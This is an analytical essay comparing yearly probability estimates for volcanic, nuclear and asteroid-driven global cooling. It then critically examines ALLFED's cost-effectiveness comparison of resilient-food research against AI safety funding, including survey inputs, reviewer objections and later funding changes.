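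Neither curve has an upper limit. In CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, a 2024 summary on which ALLFED and others commented, Vasco Grilo estimated from soot simulations that the globe cools about 54% as much as cropland. If the same ratio holds for eruptions, McGraw's limit of 1.5°C of global cooling means at most 2.8°C over cropland. Applying this limit would hardly change the chance of reaching 1°C, but it would rule out volcanic winters of 4°C.

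### Asteroids and comets

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes a simulation of 5 million near-Earth objects, three of which hit the Earth. The resulting estimate is about one impact every 11,000 years for objects at least 140 m across. It would have been one every 17,000 years with two simulated hits, or one every 8,300 years with four.

An object of that size could devastate a region but would not reduce sunlight worldwide. That takes an asteroid roughly 1 km across or larger, and astronomers estimate that a little over 900 of these are near the Earth's orbit. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population, puts the average impact probability at 1.5 in a billion per object per year. Multiplying the two gives a total impact probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year. The three-hit simulation has a higher probability per object, which would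 raise the total to about 1 in 270,000 a year.

Surveys have found about 95% of kilometre-sized near-Earth asteroids, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The chance that one of the undiscovered 5% will hit in a given year is only about 1 in 14 million. Comets from the outer solar system add a little to this risk because they can arrive with little warning. Surveys are much less complete for smaller asteroids. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023) estimated that 38% of those above 140 m had been catalogued, and expected NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope to raise this to about 76% after five years.

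Even at 1 in 700,000, the risk from asteroids is about 1,400 times lower than CEARCH's volcanic figure and 140 times lower than its nuclear one, so leaving impacts out of the total makes no practical difference.

### Adding up the hazards

At these low rates the yearly chances simply add. CEARCH's model gives 0.2% for volcanoes and 0.02% for nuclear war, both for cooling of at least 1°C over land:

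0.0020 + 0.0002 = 0.0022, or about 1 in 450

This is close to the 1 in 400 that CEARCH states. Volcanoes account for about nine tenths of it.

Nuclear winter made up more than 95% of CEARCH's 2023 total of 1 in 4,000 a year, so supereruptions contributed at most about 1 in 80,000. The same commenter who raised the sixth-century eruptions objected that the report's supereruption rate was outdated and ten times too low. Replacing it with Rougier's 1 in 17,000 would have raised the total only to about 1 in 3,300. This correction explains about 2% of the increase between the two reports, and smaller eruptions explain nearly all the rest.

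Whether these smaller eruptions belong in the total depends on how many people they would kill. For cooling of 1 to 2.65°C, Pinsent assumes an 80% chance that nobody starves, an 18% chance that food trade breaks down and 3% of humanity dies, and a 2% chance that countries also fail to adapt and 6% dies. The expected death toll is about 0.6% of humanity, or nearly 50 million people. Grilo thinks this is far too high. He estimates that Tambora killed about 0.2% of Europeans, after a large allowance for unrecorded deaths, and that the same eruption today would kill only about 0.01% of humanity because people are so much richer.

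Pinsent replied that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, so the past is a poor guide to what export bans would do now. He added that damage rises faster than temperature falls, and that Tambora is at the bottom of his range. These are good reasons to expect more deaths than Grilo does, but the result still depends heavily on Pinsent's guess that trade has a one-in-five chance of collapsing.

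| Event | Threshold | Chance per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur-rich eruption | More sulfur than Tambora | 1 in 740 | Lin and colleagues |
| Large eruption | Magnitude 7 or more | 1 in 1,200 | Rougier and colleagues |
| Supereruption | Magnitude 8 or more | 1 in 17,000 | Rougier and colleagues |
| Volcanic cooling | At least 1°C over land | 1 in 500 | CEARCH, 2024 |
| Nuclear cooling | At least 1°C over land | 1 in 5,000 | CEARCH, 2024 |
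| Asteroid impact | About 1 km or more across | 1 in 700,000 | Calculated with *NEOMOD 2* |
| Any ASRS, 2023 estimate | Severe; excludes VEI 7 eruptions | 1 in 4,000 | CEARCH |
| Any ASRS, 2024 estimate | At least 1°C over land | 1 in 400 | CEARCH |
| Inadvertent US–Russian war | None for cooling | 0.78%, or 1 in 130 | Denkenberger and colleagues, S model |
| 10% shortfall | 3% to 30% of world food, any cause | 3% (S model), 0.9% (E model) | Denkenberger and colleagues |

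ALLFED's 2022 paper contains no total for ASRSs. The closest figure is its estimate for a 10% shortfall, with a 90% range of 1% to 8% a year in the S model and 0.5% to 1.5% in the E model. Denkenberger and colleagues support these inputs by arguing that there are many more ways to have a regional nuclear war than a full-scale one, and by citing a UK government estimate that the chance of extreme weather on several continents is about 1% a year and rising. The weather alone would account for the E model's entire 0.9%, so adding the shortfall estimate to ALLFED's war rate would not produce an ASRS total.

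### Why ALLFED puts war first

Denkenberger and colleagues rank full-scale nuclear war above eruptions and impacts, but by eruptions they mean supereruptions. War is clearly more likely than a supereruption if their war rate is anywhere near correct, since 0.78% a year is more than 100 times Rougier's 1 in 17,000. CEARCH reaches the opposite ranking because it uses a lower threshold of 1°C, which includes Tambora-sized eruptions, and a war rate about eight times lower.

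Besides disputing CEARCH's nuclear inputs, ALLFED argued in its comments on the 2024 report that the most extreme catastrophes matter most for the long-term future, which is why it concentrates on them. Pinsent replied that mild and moderate cooling makes up more of the threat than people who study nuclear winter tend to assume. ALLFED also suggested that he had left out supereruptions, which it expects to add about as many deaths as VEI 7 eruptions. He replied that the upper end of his volcanic curve already covers them.

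The two rankings differ less than they appear to. Combining ALLFED's war rate with Pinsent's rerun for wars of more than 1,000 detonations gives at least a 0.2% chance a year of nuclear cooling of 1°C, which matches CEARCH's volcanic figure of 1 in 500. At 4°C, war may also be the more likely cause on CEARCH's numbers. Its nuclear figure is 1 in 100,000 a year, while scaling down its volcanic figure along the two curves above gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 4 million. The eruption rates predict more severe cooling than the temperature record does, so the gap could be smaller or even reversed. CEARCH expects nuclear cooling to do more damage when it happens, because a war would also wreck the international cooperation that a food emergency requires.

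## How the yearly figure is used to compare food resilience with AI safety

ALLFED's war rate is best known from a 2022 comparison of charitable spending by Denkenberger and colleagues. They compared how much good a dollar does in research on resilient foods and in AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They chose AI safety because people who study existential risks (threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects) tend to rank it first. If research on resilient foods did more good per dollar, it could arguably be ranked first instead.

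The paper compares food resilience with AI safety by expressing every loss as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, the total value that people and their descendants could ever achieve. It uses percentages because nobody can put a number on that total.

### From a yearly chance to a value per dollar

For nuclear war, the food side of the calculation is

value per dollar = (yearly chance × share of potential lost × share of that loss prevented × years of protection) / cost

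In the S model the yearly chance of full-scale war averages 0.6% over the years ahead. On average, the surveyed researchers expect such a war to destroy 42% of long-term potential and expect preparation to prevent 30% of that loss. The preparation stays useful for 20 years and costs $80 million. These means give

0.006 × 0.42 × 0.30 × 20 ≈ 0.015

0.015 / 80,000,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

$80 million would save about 1.5% of everything humanity could achieve. The S model then deducts about 4% for moral hazard, the possibility that governments with a food plan would fear nuclear war less and so keep larger arsenals.

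The same preparation would help in a 10% food shortfall. In the S model, such shortfalls have a 3% probability each year, and each one causes a 13% loss of long-term potential. With the same 30% and 20 years, these shortfalls add another 2.3%, more than war contributes.

For AI safety, the comparison starts with the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next 100 years, which Denkenberger and colleagues estimate in two ways. The first multiplies a 16% chance of existential catastrophe from any cause by the 26% share attributed to AI, which gives 4.2%. The second estimates the AI risk directly, at 8%. They give the first estimate two thirds of the weight, so the combined figure is 5.4%.

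The paper next estimates the effect of adding one more researcher. It assumes that the field will have 500 researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. It also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of effort achieves the same amount, so the next researcher achieves about 1.4 times (1/ln 2) the average of the 500 who would double the field. Each recruit also draws in others, so adding one person now eventually adds 2.3. A researcher's career costs $6 million.

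0.054 × (0.03 / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per researcher

1.0 × 10⁻⁵ / 6,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per dollar

The paper projects that AI safety will receive $3 billion anyway, enough for 500 careers at $6 million each. It therefore compares food resilience with the next dollar spent on AI safety beyond that $3 billion.

By this arithmetic, resilient foods do about 110 times as much good per dollar as AI safety through war alone, and about 280 times as much with the shortfalls included. The published simulation gives a ratio of only 20. It draws each input at random from its range 32,000 times and averages the results, which can give a very different answer from a single calculation using the average of each input. Part of the gap likely comes from the number of AI safety researchers, which the simulation divides by. It describes this number with a bell curve whose 90% range is 90 to 1,000,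 so a few draws land close to zero. Those draws make each researcher look enormously productive and raise the average for AI safety. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### The published results

| Money spent on resilient foods | S model: ratio to AI safety | S model: confidence | E model: ratio to AI safety | E model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
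| Average over the whole programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The confidence is the share of simulated draws in which food resilience did better than AI safety. It covers only the uncertainty inside the model. Denkenberger and colleagues say the difficulty of predicting civilisation's long-run course significantly reduces their overall confidence. They also consider the percentages more reliable than the ratios, which a few extreme draws can dominate.

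The next dollar is worth far more than the 100 millionth because returns are logarithmic, so the value of a further dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. By 2022, people had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods for catastrophes. The next dollar's advantage has since shrunk. By 2023, one funder alone had given ALLFED $2.9 million, and a team at Penn State University had received about $3 million for similar work. With $6 million spent, the S model's figure of 400 would fall to roughly 70.

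To see how robust the result was, Denkenberger and colleagues moved inputs to the pessimistic end of their ranges until AI safety won. For the next dollar, the S model needed three changes:

- a war rate of 0.0048% a year
- a loss of only 0.005% of long-term potential from a 10% shortfall
- preparation that prevents only 3% of the damage from war

The E model needed similar changes to the same three inputs, plus a cost of $100 million and a useful life of 30 years.

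This test starts with food resilience ahead by 100 or 400 to 1. At the 100 millionth dollar, its lead is only 4 or 6 to 1, so much smaller changes can reverse the result. In the E model, almost all the value comes from war, and the average war rate is 0.5% a year. Replacing that rate with CEARCH's 0.10% divides every ratio by five, which lowers the 4 to 1 ratio to 0.8 to 1 and puts AI safety narrowly ahead at that margin. The S model would change less because, by the arithmetic above, more than half of its value comes from shortfalls. Its most influential input is the damage that a 10% shortfall does to the long-term future.

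### Eight answers to a survey

That input comes from a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, of whom four had ties to ALLFED and two co-wrote the paper. In each run, the simulation picks one of the eight answers at random. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that people close to ALLFED might overrate both the damage from war and the benefit of resilient foods, and that the wording of the questions assumed some benefit.

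The survey's estimate of the long-term potential lost in a full-scale war is 42%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated 30%, which gives the survey some support, but Sandberg's figure in the E model is 7%. The gap between the survey and Sandberg is far wider for 10% shortfalls, where the survey average is a 13% loss and his figure is 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. One of the survey's examples of such a shortfall was an eruption like Tambora's. The world recovered from Tambora without obvious lasting harm, which is some evidence against the 13% figure, though it is only one case.

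The survey answers also fit badly with the AI side of the same model. In the S model, wars and shortfalls together destroy an expected 0.64% of long-term potential a year, or nearly half of it over a century. The AI side, however, uses a figure of 16% for existential risk from all causes over that century. Some of the food-side losses could be lasting damage that falls short of an existential catastrophe, but a gap this wide still tilts the comparison towards food, because only the AI risk has to fit within the 16%. The E model avoids this problem because its wars and shortfalls destroy only about 3.5% of long-term potential over a century. Its results therefore deserve more weight, even though they rest on one person's judgement.

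### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers recruited by The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, rated the paper 40, 65 and 80 out of 100 (Taylor, 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the lowest rating and objected that the paper compares resilient foods only with AI safety, not with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food could then look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and if both did harm, the ratio would not show it. Denkenberger and colleagues replied with an outside benchmark from the funder Open Philanthropy, which put the cost-effectiveness of its last dollar at $200 trillion per world saved. They estimated that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. This supplies the missing baseline, but the estimate for food still comes from the same model and survey.

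The scenario without charitable funding must also include what companies would do by themselves. In a 10% shortfall, resilient foods help the poor only if they cost less than ordinary food at crisis prices. Bates argued that anyone who could make such food would earn large profits, so firms might develop it without charity. The paper responds that companies already making protein from gas or sugar from wood are not planning for global catastrophes. This is evidence of a gap in planning, but weaker evidence that the foods would not exist.

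Bates was most sceptical of the cost. He found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war, when the plan also needs raw materials and working supply chains after the war. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but gave no new figure. If the true cost were ten times higher, the average ratios of 20 and 10 would drop to 2 and 1.

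He also questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns, because early spending on inventing a food achieves nothing until the invention works. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that the programme has many parts, and that cheap early research already raises the chance of success. The point about early research is persuasive for planning and for telling governments which foods to use, but less so for building pilot factories.

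Anca Hanea, who models uncertainty, asked whether the two halves of the model are independent. They are not, as the paper acknowledges, because a nuclear war could delay AI or change who builds it, and AI in military command systems could change the chance of war. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, worried that policymakers would mistake the 84% figure for a frequency observed in experiments, when it comes from layers of expert opinion.

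### How much of the future a nuclear war would destroy

The 42% matters as much to the result as the yearly chance of war, and it is much harder to check. One approach is to ask how likely nuclear war is to cause extinction. In 2024 Vasco Grilo estimated this at about 6 in a trillion a year, from two calculations. One extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and gave 6 in 100 trillion. The other multiplied three factors:

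1.31% (a nuclear attack) × 4.22% (too little food worldwide) × 1 in a million (extinction) ≈ 6 in 10 billion

Grilo took the geometric mean of the two results. His figure of 1 in a million is based on how long a typical mammal species lasts, roughly one million years. A commenter objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, so using it for a famine year assumes that famine adds no danger. Grilo answered that humans normally have far more food than other mammals, and that only a famine would put them in a comparable position.

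Other estimates are far higher. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, or 10 in a million a year. Grilo takes Ord's figure for extinction alone to be about 5 in a million a year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced similar or higher numbers.

| Estimate | What it measures | Per million, per year |
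|---|---|---|
| S model (0.6% × 42%) | Expected share of long-term potential lost through war | 2,500 |
| E model (0.5% × 7%) | Expected share of long-term potential lost through war | 350 |
| Tournament, existential risk experts | Extinction | 61 |
| Tournament, nuclear experts | Extinction | 43 |
| Ord, as Grilo reads him | Extinction | 5 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 4 |
| Grilo | Extinction | 0.000006 |

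Grilo's figure is too low to use as a betting probability, because nobody has enough evidence about a collapse of farming to be that sure. Another commenter pointed out that if there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 10 in a million, the average is at least 1 in a million. Grilo accepted the principle but expected his estimate to stay extremely low.

A more basic reply is that extinction is the wrong measure. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Grilo that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, but argued that most of the harm to the future would be indirect. A war that wrecked Russia and the NATO countries could leave an authoritarian state to build the most powerful AI and make its own rule permanent. The war could also release hidden stocks of biological weapons. Denkenberger and colleagues consider similar routes to lasting harm, including totalitarianism and AI that locks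 in worse values.

Shulman's argument makes a large loss from war more plausible, but it weakens the next factor in the calculation. Seaweed farms would not restore the balance of power after a war, so they could prevent only the indirect harm caused by hunger. Shulman thought his point applied less to measures that protect countries outside the war, and he favoured AI for the sake of future generations. ALLFED's case therefore depends on famine being a main cause of later conflict and collapse, and the survey's 30% is the only number supporting it in the S model.

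### An independent estimate

In 2022, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, separately estimated the cost-effectiveness of a series of pilot projects, costing $10 million to $100 million, to show that production of resilient foods can expand quickly. The result was about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk removed, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The $260 million figure is the median of 11 runs of Buhl's simulation, because the result varied between runs. Buhl spent about ten hours on the estimate and another five to ten revising it with ALLFED's input.

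Buhl and ALLFED disagree mainly about the consequences of a nuclear war. Buhl put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war leads to existential catastrophe at 0.12% to 2%, while the loss in the S model is 1% to 90%. Buhl considered food shortages almost exclusively, whereas ALLFED's respondents probably considered every effect of the war.

Converting the estimates to one unit gives the common baseline Bates wanted. In the table, a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk counts as saving a millionth of long-term potential.

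| Estimate | Cost of a one-in-a-million improvement |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, S model means, war only | $5,300 |
| Resilient foods, E model means, war only | $7,600 |
| Resilient food pilots, Buhl's median | $2.6 million |
| AI safety after $3 billion, 2022 means | $570,000 |
| AI safety after $3 billion, 2022 median | $2.5 million |
| AI safety, *Introducing Impact List* | $1.2 million |

On Buhl's estimate, resilient foods are about 500 times as expensive as the S model's means imply, and roughly as expensive as AI safety. The estimate is rough, with a range spanning three orders of magnitude, but it is the only food estimate here that does not come from ALLFED's researchers.

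### What has changed since 2022

Denkenberger returned to the comparison in July 2026, in a discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, a post presenting a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. The last row of the table gives the website's figure for AI safety. Denkenberger conceded that outside analyses had rated ALLFED and AI safety as more nearly equal than the published papers did, but he argued that the relative value of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on food resilience had changed little. The website's $1.2 million is close to the 2022 median of $2.5 million. AI safety will receive much more than $3 billion, which lowers the value of each additional dollar there. The war in Ukraine and the destabilising effects of AI have raised the yearly nuclear risk. But AI that matches or exceeds human abilities is now expected sooner, which leaves fewer years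 in which a nuclear war could matter.

The agreement between the two AI figures is weak evidence, because most of the website's estimates came from language models that drew on earlier research of the same kind. The growth in spending is much better established. The 2022 paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million that year and that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026. Philanthropy would take several years to reach $3 billion at this pace, but Denkenberger also counts the pay of safety staff at AI companies. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar for AI safety would be worth a quarter as much at a total of $12 billion as at $3 billion.

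A different estimate of AI risk could shift the result either way. Ord's book gives about 10% over a century, nearly twice the model's 5.4%, so using it would nearly halve every ratio. Grilo's guess for extinction from AI is about 0.1% over a century, but his nuclear estimate is so much lower that he still strongly favours AI safety.

Shorter timelines have the clearest effect on the food side. Denkenberger and colleagues themselves expect advanced AI to end the usefulness of food preparation, either by destroying humanity or by providing technology that copes with any famine. A yearly hazard then counts only until that AI arrives. At 0.6% a year, the chance of at least one war is

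over 20 years: 1 − 0.994²⁰ ≈ 11%

over 5 years: 1 − 0.994⁵ ≈ 3%

If advanced AI arrives in 5 years, the S model's ratio for the 100 millionth dollar falls from 6 to about 1.5. The E model's ratio falls by a much larger factor, from 4 to about 0.3, because its preparation lasts about 75 years on average. Shortfalls account for more than half of the S model's value, so a higher risk of war alone would restore its ratio only if the yearly chance of war rose from 0.6% to about 5%. Denkenberger gives no figure for how much that chance has risen. AI safety spending of $12 billion would also restore the S model's ratio, but restoring the E model's ratio would take about $45 billion.

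Short timelines also change the calculation for AI safety. A researcher hired now would have only a few years to contribute but would cost a fraction of the $6 million needed for a whole career, so the net effect on the value of a dollar is unclear. For food resilience, the delay before preparations are ready reduces the value of spending further. If the research and pilots take two of the five years, the chance of a war in the remaining three is only 1.8%.
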